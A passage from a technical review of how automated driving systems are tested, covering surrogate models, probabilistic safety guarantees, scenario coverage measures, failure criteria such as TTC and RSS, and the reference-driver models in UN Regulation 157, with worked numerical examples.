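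Other studies have found clear benefits from surrogates that only guide the search. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (Nejati, Sorokin and colleagues, 2023) repeats an earlier experiment with a method that learns a decision tree from completed runs. The tree marks regions of the parameter space where dangerous results are common, and NSGA-II then searches inside them. The simulator still runs every scenario. The method found 1.8 times as many distinct critical scenarios as NSGA-II alone in the original study, on emergency braking, and 2.7 times as many in the repetition, on an automated parking system. However, two scenarios counted as distinct if they differed in even one parameter, so these numbers may include many near-copies.

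Nejati and colleagues also reviewed 14 surrogate methods. Twelve keep updating the surrogate as new results arrive, and the other two use surrogates that engineers designed by hand, so none relied on a surrogate that was learned once and left unchanged.

### What a probabilistic guarantee covers

Some researchers try to turn a surrogate's predictions into a formal statement about safety. Li, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *QuantiVA*, did this for Interfuser, a research driving system that led CARLA's public leaderboard at the time. The method has four steps:

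1. Define ρ(x) as the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any other road user when the simulator runs scenario x. The run passes if ρ(x) is at least 0.2 metres.
2. Train a small neural network f to predict ρ.
3. Draw K new scenarios at random, simulate them all, and record the largest difference between f and ρ. Call this difference λ.
4. Use a verification program to prove that f(x) − λ is at least 0.2 metres for every x in the parameter ranges. Such a proof is feasible because f is small and consists of simple linear pieces.

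The guarantee rests on a theorem about random samples. If

K ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/η) + 1),

then, with confidence of at least 1 − η, the prediction is wrong by more than λ in at most a share ε of scenarios. The study used ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, which requires 1,582 simulations. The 99.9% confidence refers to bad luck in drawing these scenarios.

Li, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, an earlier version of the work, write the conclusion as a chain of inequalities. With the 0.2-metre threshold, it reads

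P(ρ ≥ 0.2) ≥ P(ρ ≥ f − λ) ≥ P(|f − ρ| ≤ λ) ≥ 1 − ε.

The first inequality holds because f − λ is always at least 0.2. The second holds because ρ is at least f − λ whenever the prediction is within λ of the truth. So, with 99.9% confidence, the simulated system keeps its distance in at least 99% of scenarios.

A run of 688 random scenarios with no failure would support the same bound without a surrogate. If a system failed in more than 1% of scenarios, the chance of seeing no failure in that many random runs would be below 0.1%. The surrogate adds information about where the margin is small, which helps engineers decide what to investigate.

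The proof also requires accurate predictions. In one emergency-braking scenario, λ was 8.21 metres, so the network would have had to predict a distance of at least 8.41 metres everywhere. Restricting the test to higher sun positions reduced λ to 1.32 metres, and the proof succeeded for that part of the range. The large errors also led the researchers to a fault in Interfuser, which sometimes stopped for red lights that were still far away.

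The study examined nine variants of five traffic situations. It proved two of them safe over the whole parameter range and two others over part of it. The researchers then ran a 14-day genetic search on the braking and pedestrian-following scenarios. The search found no failures where the proof had succeeded. In one pedestrian-following scenario proved safe over only part of the range, it found six failures in 3,150 runs, all outside that part. A scenario that meets the 99% bound can therefore still contain failures.

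### What the guarantee leaves out

The 99% refers to the distribution the tester draws scenarios from. Li and colleagues sampled evenly over 12 parameters, eight of which described the weather and the position of the sun. Real traffic does not follow this distribution. Suppose the system always fails in one corner that makes up 0.5% of the parameter space, and nowhere else, but 10% of real encounters fall there. The guarantee would still hold, although the system would fail in 10% of real encounters.

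The bound is also loose for a safety decision. Even if real cut-ins followed the sampling distribution, with one cut-in per 20 miles, a 1% failure rate would mean a failure every 2,000 miles. Lowering ε to 1 in 100,000 would take about 1.6 million simulations, or about seven years on one machine at the study's average of 2.34 minutes each.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the simulator's realism, because both f and λ come from simulated distances. If the simulator makes the brakes too strong, the system appears safer in every run, and the theorem still holds for those runs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot be applied directly to real roads, where sampling conditions evenly is difficult or impossible.

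Discarding test runs can also limit what the guarantee covers. In the 2022 study, another driving system, LAV, stopped in the middle of the road for no reason in 1 of 3,000 runs of one scenario and 26 of 3,000 runs of another. The researchers discarded these runs and retrained the surrogate, which reduced λ from 13.4 to 0.7 metres in the first scenario and from 12.0 to 2.7 metres in the second. The new bounds apply only when this fault does not occur.

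### When a software update makes a surrogate stale

A surrogate learns from one version of the ADS, in one vehicle, in one simulator. It becomes out of date when a change to any of these alters the results of scenarios it covers. A new map of a distant city would probably not affect a surrogate for motorway cut-ins, but a retrained object detector might. Lambertenghi and colleagues say more generally that after an update, developers have to reconsider the test evidence for every claim the update affects. Changes in traffic or weather are harder to notice than software updates, which have version numbers.

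The share of results that change can understate the problem. In Xu and colleagues' parking task, only 2% of logged results changed with the final agent. But 71 of the roughly 118 logged failures that the researchers repeated had become passes, and 20 passes had become failures. If a surrogate were trained on the old log, most of the failures it learned from would no longer occur. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the same scenario can end differently when repeated.

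A tester can check an old surrogate by repeating some of its training scenarios with the new software. If 300 randomly chosen repetitions produce no changed verdict, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of verdicts have changed. At 47 seconds each, this takes about four hours. But if failures make up less than 1% of scenarios, the verdict on every one of them could have changed without the check revealing it. The tester should therefore also repeat known failures and scenarios near the boundary. The update may still have introduced a failure in a scenario the tester did not repeat. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for experiments that measure how many wrong verdicts such targeted checks miss compared with full retesting.

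### Reusing a surrogate in new situations

Reusing a surrogate can fail even if the software stays the same. Xu and colleagues tested their surrogates on parking spaces that weren't in the training data. They measured how often each surrogate gave a randomly chosen failure a higher danger score than a randomly chosen pass, where guessing would give 50%. DreamTest's result fell from 82% for familiar spaces to 63% for new ones, and a simpler neural network's fell from 68% to 43%.

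Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) examined reuse more directly in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, although their results for drones may not carry over to cars. They trained a neural network to predict how close a drone would come to two obstacles on a straight flight. They used 80% of their 2,716 simulated flights for training and the rest for validation. To reuse the network on other routes, they rotated and shifted one section of each route until it lined up with the original flight.

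The surrogate's typical error (root mean square) was 0.50 metres on the validation flights, but 0.71, 1.35 and 1.46 metres on three other routes. These errors are large compared with the 1.5-metre distance below which a flight counted as critical. The route with the smallest error crossed the obstacle area once, like the training flight, while the others crossed it two and three times. The network had no data on how obstacles would affect these extra crossings. The selection of tests may also explain part of the increase, because the researchers measured the error on flights that the surrogate had picked as dangerous.

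The surrogate was still useful for choosing tests. Of 900 simulated flights it helped select, 375 (42%) were critical, compared with about 10% of the randomly generated training flights. Another 452 stayed at least 1.5 metres from the obstacles, and 73 ran out of time. If Shrinah and colleagues had recorded the predictions as results instead of running the simulator, about half of the reported near misses would have been false.

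## How much of the space of situations has been tested?

Testers use searches and surrogate models to choose which scenarios to run, but neither method shows how many kinds of situation the tests leave out. Engineers measure this with *scenario coverage*, the share of a set of situations that the tests include, so a coverage figure is meaningless unless that set is defined.

The cut-in with three parameters has 8,000 combinations if the tester divides each range into 20 intervals, so 800 runs with different combinations cover 10% of them. With eight intervals per range, there are only 512 combinations, and the same 800 runs might cover them all. If the tester goes back to 20 intervals and adds rain as a fourth parameter, the 800 runs cover 0.5%.

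In 2015, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae proposed that a useful measure of coverage must be a percentage and that 100% must be achievable in practice. De Gelder and colleagues adopt both conditions. The distance driven and the number of scenarios run fail the first condition because they have no upper limit. The number of failures found also fails it, because nobody knows how many failures exist. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review from the European project SUNRISE, sorts published measures by these conditions. One measure in the review treats each recorded scenario as covering a small region of the parameter space around it. This gives a percentage, but it reaches 100% only with infinite data.

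### The main measures

Each measure in this table divides the number of items covered by the total number.

| Measure | Items covered | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter grid | Cells that contain at least one test | kᵈ cells, for d parameters with k intervals each |
| Pairwise | Pairs of values that occur together in at least one test | Σ kᵢkⱼ over all pairs of parameters i and j |
| Scenario class | Classes that occur at least once | All classes that a classification tree allows |
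| Situation | Starting situations that occur at least once | All starting situations on a predefined list |
| Physical | Patterns of surroundings that the vehicle could reach and sense | All patterns that the chosen description allows |
| Neuron | Neurons that at least one test activates | All neurons in the network |
| Software setting | Settings whose change alters the result of at least one test | All settings of the driving software |

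With a parameter grid, one test represents its whole cell. In the earlier surrogate example, the system needed a gap of 17.5 metres to avoid a collision. If a cell runs from 15 to 20 metres, a test at 18 metres passes and the cell counts as covered, although the system fails at 16 metres. Smaller cells reduce this error, but there are soon too many to test.

One way to avoid testing every combination of parameter values is to check each parameter's range separately, as a method in the SUNRISE review does. With ten parameters and ten intervals each, ten tests can cover every interval, but they include only ten of the ten billion combinations.

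### Pairwise coverage

Pairwise coverage is a compromise between these two extremes. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, proposed it for checking whether a set of images includes the conditions that a neural network will meet. Their example has three conditions:

- Weather: sunny, cloudy or rainy.
- Road surface: stone, mud or tarmac.
- Road shape: straight or curvy.

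There are 9 pairs of weather and surface, 6 of weather and shape, and 6 of surface and shape, for 21 pairs in total. The first image shows a sunny, straight stone road and the second a rainy, curvy tarmac road. They contain three pairs each and share none, so the coverage is 6/21, or 29%. A third image, of a cloudy, curvy mud road, adds three new pairs and raises the coverage to 9/21, or 43%. Another image of a sunny, straight stone road would not have raised the coverage.

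The advantage of pairwise testing grows with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with ten values each have 4,500 pairs of values (45 × 100) but ten billion full combinations. Each test covers 45 pairs, so full pairwise coverage takes at least 100 tests and usually more.

Full pairwise coverage can still miss failures that need three conditions at once. In the example with 21 pairs, nine well-chosen images cover every pair but only 9 of the 18 full combinations. A system that fails only on rainy, curvy tarmac roads might pass all nine. Testing every triple would catch this failure, but ten conditions with ten values each have 120,000 triples.

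Pairwise coverage also leaves out timing. A scenario labelled "rain" and "pedestrian" counts the same whether the pedestrian steps out one second before the car arrives or ten. The measure doesn't include how often each pair occurs either, so sunny weather on tarmac counts as much as rain on mud.

### Scenario classes

*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) defines each feature of a scenario as a logical rule that software can check against a recording. For example, a car is "in a junction" if its road belongs to a junction for at least 80% of the recorded moments. The rules can also describe some changes over time, such as a lane change.

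The features form a tree, because some are possible only if others are present. To count the possible classes, the software starts at the ends of the branches and counts each end as one class. If exactly one branch must apply, it adds the branches' counts. If all must apply, it multiplies them. If each branch is optional, it adds one to each count before multiplying. At a junction where the ego vehicle may turn left or go straight, with or without oncoming traffic and with or without a pedestrian crossing, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. A single recording of a left turn covers one of the eight, so the coverage is 12.5%.

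The researchers tried this on 100 simulated runs of five minutes each, with up to 200 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. They treated every vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle, which gave 113,767 short recordings and 1,104 hours of driving. The coverage depended heavily on which features they counted:

| Features | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Roads, signs and driving in relation to them | 100% |
| Weather, light and traffic density | 97% |
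| Relations to other road users | 72% |
| Roads, signs and other road users together | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

With all features, 3,702 classes never occurred. Some may be impossible, because the tree gives only an upper limit on the number of classes. Stop signs never occurred together with heavy traffic, for example, and overtaking never occurred together with a red light. A tester would have to find out whether such a combination is impossible, rare, or absent because of how the simulated cars drive. The SUNRISE review gives a clearer example of an impossible combination, rain inside a tunnel. Counting it lowers the coverage although no test is missing.

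The classes also differed greatly in frequency. When the researchers counted roads, signs and other road users, 15 classes (about 4% of those possible) accounted for 75% of the recordings. A set of tests with one example of each of these 15 would therefore have a coverage of about 4%, or 75% if the tester weighted each class by its frequency.

### Starting situations and physical surroundings

*Situation coverage* can be simpler to calculate. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) defines a situation as the spatial arrangement before the simulation begins. If a pavement has 20 possible starting places, two interchangeable pedestrians can start in 190 ways, and testing 95 of them gives 50% coverage. But runs with the same starting arrangement can develop very differently. For example, a pedestrian may wait at the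 kerb in one run and cross in the next.

*Physical coverage* describes the surroundings as they affect the moving vehicle. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) mentions one such measure, PhysCov, which combines the vehicle's dynamics with its sensor inputs to estimate the region that can influence it. For a vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second, a stationary object 25 metres ahead matters a great deal, while one 25 metres behind hardly matters. To express coverage as a percentage, a tester could divide the reachable area into five sectors and record whether the nearest object in each is close, distant or absent, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible patterns. Two scenarios with different descriptions would count only once if they produced the same pattern.

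### Coverage of the system's own behaviour

All the measures so far describe what happens around the ego vehicle, but two systems can behave differently in the same scenario. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, describe a test in which the ego vehicle should change lanes into a gap between two cars. One version of the software changes lanes and comes too close to the car in front, so the test reveals a fault. Another version keeps larger distances and never changes lanes, so the same scenario doesn't test its lane change.

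Some measures therefore examine what happens inside the software. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. It is easy to raise, because two images that activate opposite halves of a layer already show every neuron both on and off. Cheng and colleagues also object that the activation of a single neuron usually has little connection with the network's output. They count combinations of k neurons in a layer instead. If the layer has c neurons, the total number of on-off patterns is

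(c choose k) × 2ᵏ.

For pairs in a layer of 256 neurons, this gives 130,560 patterns, far more manageable than the 2²⁵⁶ for the whole layer.

Hand-written planning software has settings, such as a minimum following distance, instead of neurons. According to the SUNRISE review, a scenario covers a setting if changing that setting by a certain amount alters the simulation's result. A drive on an empty road would not cover the following distance, because there is no car to follow.

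Engineers also count the requirements that their tests address. BSI's *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), the British edition of the international standard ISO 34505, applies to systems at level 3 and above. Its published scope includes coverage of functional and technical requirements as well as of the operational domain.

### Do the recorded data cover the ODD?

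Recorded data may cover the ODD more fully than the tests do. For example, a database may contain every kind of cut-in that occurs in the ODD when the tester has run only ten of them. Replaying the whole database is not enough either. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that using recorded drives directly as tests is generally equivalent to random testing, and that each new system needs new test cases.

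For recorded data, de Gelder and colleagues measure how many examples the database contains of each scenario category with each relevant tag:

coverage = [1/(n × L × C)] × Σ min(n, N).

Here L is the number of tags, C is the number of categories, and n is the number of examples the tester wants for each combination. N is the number of examples found, and the sum runs over all combinations. If the tester wants ten examples of a combination and the database contains four, that combination contributes 4/10 of its full share.

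The researchers applied the formula to HighD, the drone recordings of German motorways, with 18 tags and ten categories. Every combination had at least ten examples, so coverage for n = 10 was 100%. For n = 100, their published counts give 96.6%. Only 12 examples showed the rarest combination, in which the ego vehicle changed lanes in front of another vehicle while a surrounding vehicle moved to the right. All 18 tags describe the type, position, speed or manoeuvre of other vehicles, so coverage could reach 100% even if the data contained no rain or darkness.

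A second group of measures checks whether the extracted scenarios include everything relevant in the recordings. About 75% of the recorded moments belonged to at least one scenario. In the rest, no other vehicle's behaviour matched any of the ten categories. Adding the category "no vehicle ahead" would raise the figure to 100% without any further driving. Replacing all the categories with "on a motorway" and "not on a motorway" would do the same, although these wouldn't describe what the other vehicles did.

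De Gelder and colleagues therefore also calculate the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario. It was 100% for vehicles up to 10 metres ahead in the same lane. It was much lower when they included vehicles behind, because only one of the ten categories gave a main part to a vehicle that might stay behind the ego vehicle throughout. A stricter version counts only the moments at which each vehicle is relevant:

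coverage = average over all relevant vehicles of (time in a scenario / time near the ego vehicle).

Detection errors affect these figures too. If the software wrongly detects a scenario, the coverage rises, and if it overlooks one, the coverage falls.

The SUNRISE review distinguishes coverage from *completeness*, which is whether each scenario's description contains all the necessary information. A database could cover every kind of cut-in but omit the colours of the cars. Its descriptions would then be incomplete for an ADS whose cameras respond differently to different colours, but not for one that ignores colour. The review treats the frequency of each scenario as a separate quantity, called *exposure*, and suggests using it to weight the evidence in a safety case. De Gelder and colleagues leave open how much coverage is enough. They point out that a deployed vehicle may meet conditions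 outside its ODD, which full coverage of the ODD would not include.

### Predicting coverage labels cheaply

Measures that use classes or tags require someone to label every recording. Yildiz and colleagues report that a person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label a scene lasting 5 to 15 seconds. Their tool, SCOUT, predicts the labels from data that the vehicle's perception software has already computed. They call it a surrogate model, but it replaces the labelling rather than a simulation run.

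The researchers used 68 types of conflict, such as one car turning across another's path, and 90,000 scenes from vehicles operated by the company Nuro. They first trained a large vision-language model on 8,000 labelled scenes. They then used that model to label another 80,000 scenes and trained SCOUT on most of those. SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds per scene and needs 1.6 GB of graphics memory, compared with 69.4 seconds and 42.7 GB for the large model.

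On 2,000 test scenes, SCOUT detected 79% of the conflicts on average, and 82% of its detections were correct. The large model detected 82% of the conflicts, and 86% of its detections were correct. A mostly automated tool produced the reference labels, so these figures measure agreement with that tool and not necessarily with a careful human.

Such errors matter most for rare conflicts. Suppose a conflict type occurs in none of 10,000 scenes, but the model wrongly reports it in 0.1% of them. The tester would find ten apparent examples and count the type as covered. SCOUT is therefore better for finding candidates for a person to check than for confirming that a rare type is present.

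### How many types has nobody recorded?

A database cannot directly show which types of scenario are missing from it, but statistics can put an upper limit on how common a missing type is likely to be. If a type makes up a share p of all encounters, about 3/p independent recordings give a 95% chance of including it at least once, by the same reasoning as the 3/n rule for road deaths.

Hauer and colleagues extend this to a whole list of types. They use the *coupon collector's problem*, which asks how many football stickers a collector must buy to own every player. The method has four steps:

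1. Count how often each known type occurs in the recordings.
2. Add an imaginary type with a chosen frequency, and scale down the others so that the total remains 100%.
3. Draw types at random until every type has appeared, and repeat this many times.
4. Find the number of draws, S, that is enough in 95% of the repetitions.

If the database contains more than S scenarios and no new type appeared during collection, the researchers regard the list as complete for types at least as common as the imaginary one.

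For an imaginary type with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, S was 2,991 with 15 known types and 3,001 with 45, almost exactly the 3,000 given by the simple calculation, 3/p. But S rose to 46,007 when the list included known types as rare as 1 in 10,000, because the draws had to include those types as well.

Whether a dataset counts as complete depends on how finely the tester divides the scenarios. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* used a neural network to sort 9,841 scenarios from HighD into categories. For a hypothetical scenario type with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, the number of scenarios required was 3,853 with 64 categories, 29,986 with 128, and 35,773 with 253. By this criterion, the dataset was complete with 64 categories but far from complete with 128. These numbers are approximate because the researchers limited the repetitions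 to 100,000. They also selected roughly equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and drives without a lane change, so the frequencies were not those of real traffic.

The coupon-collector method can rule out a single common type, but many very rare types could still add up to a substantial share of encounters. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, addresses that total. If n is the number of recorded scenarios and N₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once among them, then

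share of future encounters of unseen types ≈ N₁/n.

If a database contains 10,000 scenarios and 50 of them are the only example of their type, the estimated chance that the next scenario will be of a new type is 50/10,000, or 0.5%. The reasoning is that if we remove one scenario at random and treat it as the next encounter, the chance that no other scenario in the database has the same type is exactly 50 in 10,000. A vehicle that meets one scenario per mile would therefore meet an unseen type about every 200 miles, though many of these encounters may be harmless.

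The standard error of the estimate is about √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₂ is the number of types that occur exactly twice. If N₂ is 25, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.3% to 0.7%.

Both methods assume that the recordings are independent. If researchers treat every vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle, as Schallau et al. and de Gelder et al. did, one unusual event can enter the database several times. Its type then no longer counts as seen once, so the Good-Turing estimate is too low. Recording the same short stretch of road every day has a similar effect.

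Traffic must also stay the same across places and over time. Hauer and colleagues note that drivers on German motorways have to keep to the right where possible, while American drivers do not, so a list of scenarios from one country may be incomplete for the other. Even on the same road, a new kind of vehicle would change how often each scenario occurs.

Finally, the tester must fix the classification in advance, because the choice of types can determine the estimate regardless of the traffic. If every small difference in speed defines a new type, all 10,000 scenarios are unique and the estimate is 100%. If there are only two types, "motorway" and "other road", and both are common, the estimate is 0%.

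### Mapping safe and unsafe regions without a grid

Estimates of unseen types don't show whether the ADS can handle the known types. For one logical scenario, a tester wants to know which combinations of parameters are safe. *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) presents GUARD for this purpose. GUARD uses a Gaussian process, the surrogate model described earlier, instead of dividing the parameter ranges into cells.

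The surrogate predicts the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any other road user. A run passes if this distance is at least γ, here 1 metre. If the prediction for scenario x has mean m and standard deviation s, then

P(pass) = Φ((m − γ)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. GUARD labels x as safe if this probability is at least α, as unsafe if the probability of failure is at least α, and as unknown otherwise. Coverage is the share of the parameter space with a safe or unsafe label. With α = 0.7, a prediction of 1.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives an 84% chance of passing, so the scenario counts as safe. A prediction of 1.2 metres with the same standard deviation gives 66%, so it remains unknown.

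To choose the next test, GUARD looks for the largest value of

0.5 × s − |m − γ|.

This favours scenarios that are uncertain or close to the boundary between passing and failing.

The researchers tested a motion planner in ten logical scenarios, including cut-ins and motorway merges, each with five parameters and 1,000 tests. They compared GUARD with five other methods, three of which appear here. They ran separate simulations on a fine grid and interpolated between them to find where the planner actually failed.

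| Method | Coverage | Share of failing region found | Share of "safe" region that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Pairwise | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| Three-way | 92.4% | 22.5% | 20.9% |
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |

Judging by the published accuracy figures, the planner failed in roughly a fifth of the parameter space. A tester who called the whole space safe would have been wrong about as often as the grid and pairwise methods were when they labelled a scenario safe.

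GUARD was much better but still missed 41% of the failing region. Lowering α would raise its coverage without any new tests, because GUARD would then accept less certain predictions. The sizes of its regions, like the results of a search, are not failure rates.

The map is useful for comparing software versions. In GUARD's results, the unsafe share rose from 18.5% to 24.0% with a more aggressive version of the planner. GUARD also identified scenarios in which only the more aggressive version failed, such as a lane change into a lane where other vehicles were merging.

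### Does higher coverage find more failures?

The comparison by Tu and colleagues suggests that coverage is a poor guide to how many failures a method finds. Pairwise testing covered almost as much as GUARD but found less than half as much of the failing region. It also covered more than the grid but found slightly less of the failing region. But these figures measure the size of the failing region, and a large region may come from a single fault.

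There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Hauer and colleagues point out that dividing the possible inputs into groups and testing each group isn't generally better than testing at random. It helps only if the groups reflect where failures are likely. Suppose a tester divides a logical scenario into 100 equally large cells and has time for 100 tests. The system has one fault, which lies inside a single cell. These are the chances of finding it:

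| Extent of the fault | One test per cell | 100 random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the cell | 10% | 9.5% |
| The whole cell | 100% | 63% |

In the first row, 100% coverage gives almost no advantage over random tests, even though random tests would reach only about 63% of the cells. In the second row, the cell happens to match the fault, so full coverage guarantees finding it. A tester who knows the cameras work poorly in low sun should therefore give low sun its own cell.

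Franco-Vivo found that simulations can cover more situations but produce fewer useful tests. The study simulated up to five pedestrians beside a straight road and counted a test as interesting if a pedestrian stepped in front of the car while it could still avoid a collision. When there were few pedestrians, pedestrians with more capacity for making decisions produced more interesting tests but lower situation coverage than simpler pedestrians. This is partly because each test ended as soon as it became interesting, which left less time for new situations to arise. The study also didn't count whether the car passed or failed, so it can't show which pedestrians would have exposed more faults.

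## What counts as a failed test?

Testers need a test oracle, which compares a measure with a limit to determine whether a run failed. They measure near misses as well as collisions, and the same run can pass or fail depending on the measure and limit they choose.

The cut-in from the surrogate example illustrates this. The ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and the other car at 20 m/s, and the system brakes at 4 m/s² after 0.5 seconds. If the initial gap is 25 metres, the cars come within 7.5 metres of each other.

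### Measures of collisions and near misses

| Measure | Formula | Result for this cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision (TTC) | g / v | 2.5 s at lane entry, 1.9 s at its lowest |
| Required deceleration | v² / (2g) | 2.0 m/s² at lane entry |
| Post-encroachment time (PET) | t₂ − t₁ | 0.84 s |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) distance | v₁ρ + v₁²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B) | 106 m needed, 25 m available |
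| Impact speed | √(v² − 2a(g − vr)) | No impact |

g is the gap and v is the speed difference. The required deceleration is the steady braking that would just avoid a collision if it began immediately. For PET, t₁ is when one road user leaves a place and t₂ is when the next one reaches it. Here that place is where the other car's rear bumper was at lane entry. In the last row, r is the system's reaction time and a is its braking.

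RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017, calculates a safe following distance from a worst case in which the car ahead, travelling at v₂, brakes as hard as it can (B). The ego vehicle, travelling at v₁, continues for a reaction time ρ and then brakes at b. The table uses ρ = 0.75 s, b = 4 m/s² and B = 7 m/s², and omits the term for acceleration during the reaction time. Raising b to 6 m/s² reduces the required distance from 106 to 69 metres.

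The measures give different results because they capture different dangers. TTC and required deceleration depend on the speed difference. If both cars travelled at 30 m/s with two metres between them, the TTC would be infinite, although the slightest braking by the car ahead could cause a crash. RSS classes that gap as unsafe, but also many ordinary motorway gaps, so it includes rules about responsibility. A driver who cuts in too closely is to blame for the short distance, and the ego vehicle only has to respond properly. A tester who fails every run below the RSS distance ignores these rules.

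*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* sorts such measures into five groups, based on paths, evasive manoeuvres, crash energy, uncertainty, and combinations of these. It concludes that no single measure suits all scenarios.

If the cars collide, impact speed helps show how serious the crash is. With a gap of 10 metres instead of 25, the system in the example would hit the other car at a relative speed of 7.7 m/s. If the cars are equally heavy and don't bounce apart, each one's speed changes by about 3.9 m/s. Injury models convert speed changes like this into a probability of injury.

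*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) counts a collision as a "serious injury event" when the predicted probability of a serious injury reaches 5% for collisions between vehicles, 1.5% for child pedestrians, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Such limits discard information, because a hundred collisions between vehicles, each with a 4% risk of serious injury, would cause about four serious injuries but count as no events.

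An ADS can pass a test despite a collision. Under the European Commission's 2022 rules, if it cannot avoid a pedestrian or cyclist who was hidden from view, it must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

### How the limit changes the number of failures

Suppose a tester repeats the cut-in with every whole number of metres from 5 to 60 as the gap, which gives 56 runs. The speeds and the system stay the same. These are the failures under seven different rules:

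| A run fails if ... | Failures | Gaps that fail |
|---|---|---|
| the required deceleration at lane entry is 5 m/s² or more | 6 | 5–10 m |
| the cars collide although UN Regulation No. 157 requires the system to avoid it | 6 | 12–17 m |
| the cars collide | 13 | 5–17 m |
| the TTC falls below 1.5 s | 17 | 5–21 m |
| the TTC falls below 2 s | 21 | 5–25 m |
| the PET is below 1 s | 25 | 5–29 m |
| the gap at lane entry is below the RSS distance | 56 | 5–60 m |

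The first two rules give the same number of failures, but no run fails under both. The rule based on required deceleration counts the cut-ins that are hardest for any driver, while the regulation excludes those and counts collisions the system should have avoided.

Published failure counts depend on such choices too. In the SimFusion study, Sorokin and colleagues use a different rule for each scenario. A cut-in fails if the TTC falls below 0.5 seconds, which in the example above would give 13 failures, the same as counting collisions. A lane change fails if the ego vehicle comes within 0.5 metres of another vehicle or misses its goal by more than 2 metres. The average of 44 lane-change failures per search may therefore include tests in which the car kept a safe distance but did not reach its goal. Comparing methods within one scenario is still fair, because the same rule applies to all of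 them, but the 177 failures in the cut-in and the 44 in the lane change do not measure the same thing.

### Would a competent driver have avoided the crash?

Some collisions are unavoidable, so regulators and developers compare the ADS with a reference driver. The cut-in rule in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does this with the TTC limit introduced earlier, v/(12 m/s²) + 0.35 s. The limit applies to the TTC when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. If the speed difference v is 20 m/s, the limit is about 2.0 seconds, or a gap of about 40 metres.

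The original 2021 text, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, set the same conditions for cut-ins. The 2023 version kept these conditions and raised the system's top speed from 60 to 130 km/h. A further amendment, proposed in April 2026 and listed by the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, concerns incident reporting.

The European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles use a similar formula but assume slightly faster reactions, so the limit at a speed difference of 10 m/s is 1.08 seconds, compared with 1.18 under Regulation 157. For vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers, the rules assume much gentler braking, which raises the limit to 2.24 seconds. If another vehicle cuts in 20 metres ahead at this speed difference, the TTC is 2.0 seconds, so a collision would breach the rules for a driverless car but not for a driverless bus with standing passengers.

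These formulas assume that the other car keeps a constant speed. Regulation 157 also includes two computer models of a "competent and careful" driver as guidance for deciding more generally which collisions are preventable. The tester runs the scenario with a model driving. If the model avoids the collision, the collision counts as preventable.

One of these models reacts to a cut-in after a fixed delay, however abruptly the other car moves. It detects the cut-in when the other car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, and can brake 1.15 seconds later. It brakes only if the TTC is below 2 seconds, and its deceleration reaches 7.6 m/s² after a further 0.6 seconds. If the other car is 1.8 metres wide, in a 3.5-metre lane, and moves sideways at 1 m/s, the model can brake about 0.4 seconds after the regulation's reference point. At 2 m/s, it cannot brake until about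 0.8 seconds after that point.

The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts whether the two cars' paths will cross and brakes in proportion to the danger. In the 25-metre cut-in, it would brake at 4 m/s², because the gap is far under its risk threshold of roughly 110 metres. It would brake harder, at up to 6 m/s², if the gap were below 20 metres.

### How well do the reference drivers match real ones?

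Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each case, another car had cut in and the driver had braked in time. The researchers removed the driver's braking from the recording and let each model respond instead. With no response, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a collision.

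The fixed-delay model reacted in 34 cases. It braked later than the human in 27 of them, and a median of 0.5 seconds later than the human across all 34. It crashed in three cases, all with a car that moved sideways quickly. The Fuzzy Safety Model had no crashes and braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the humans. In five cases it braked more than two seconds earlier, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away.

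If the reference driver brakes too late, the tester excuses collisions that an ordinary driver would have avoided. If it brakes at every small sideways movement, it may avoid collisions that no human could, which makes the test stricter than regulators intended.

The sample is small, and the humans' perfect record is partly due to the researchers excluding crashes and distracted drivers. But only 3 of the original 685 events were crashes. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues believe the group drove no more safely than average. A model of a careful driver should therefore have done at least as well.

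### Waymo's attentive driver

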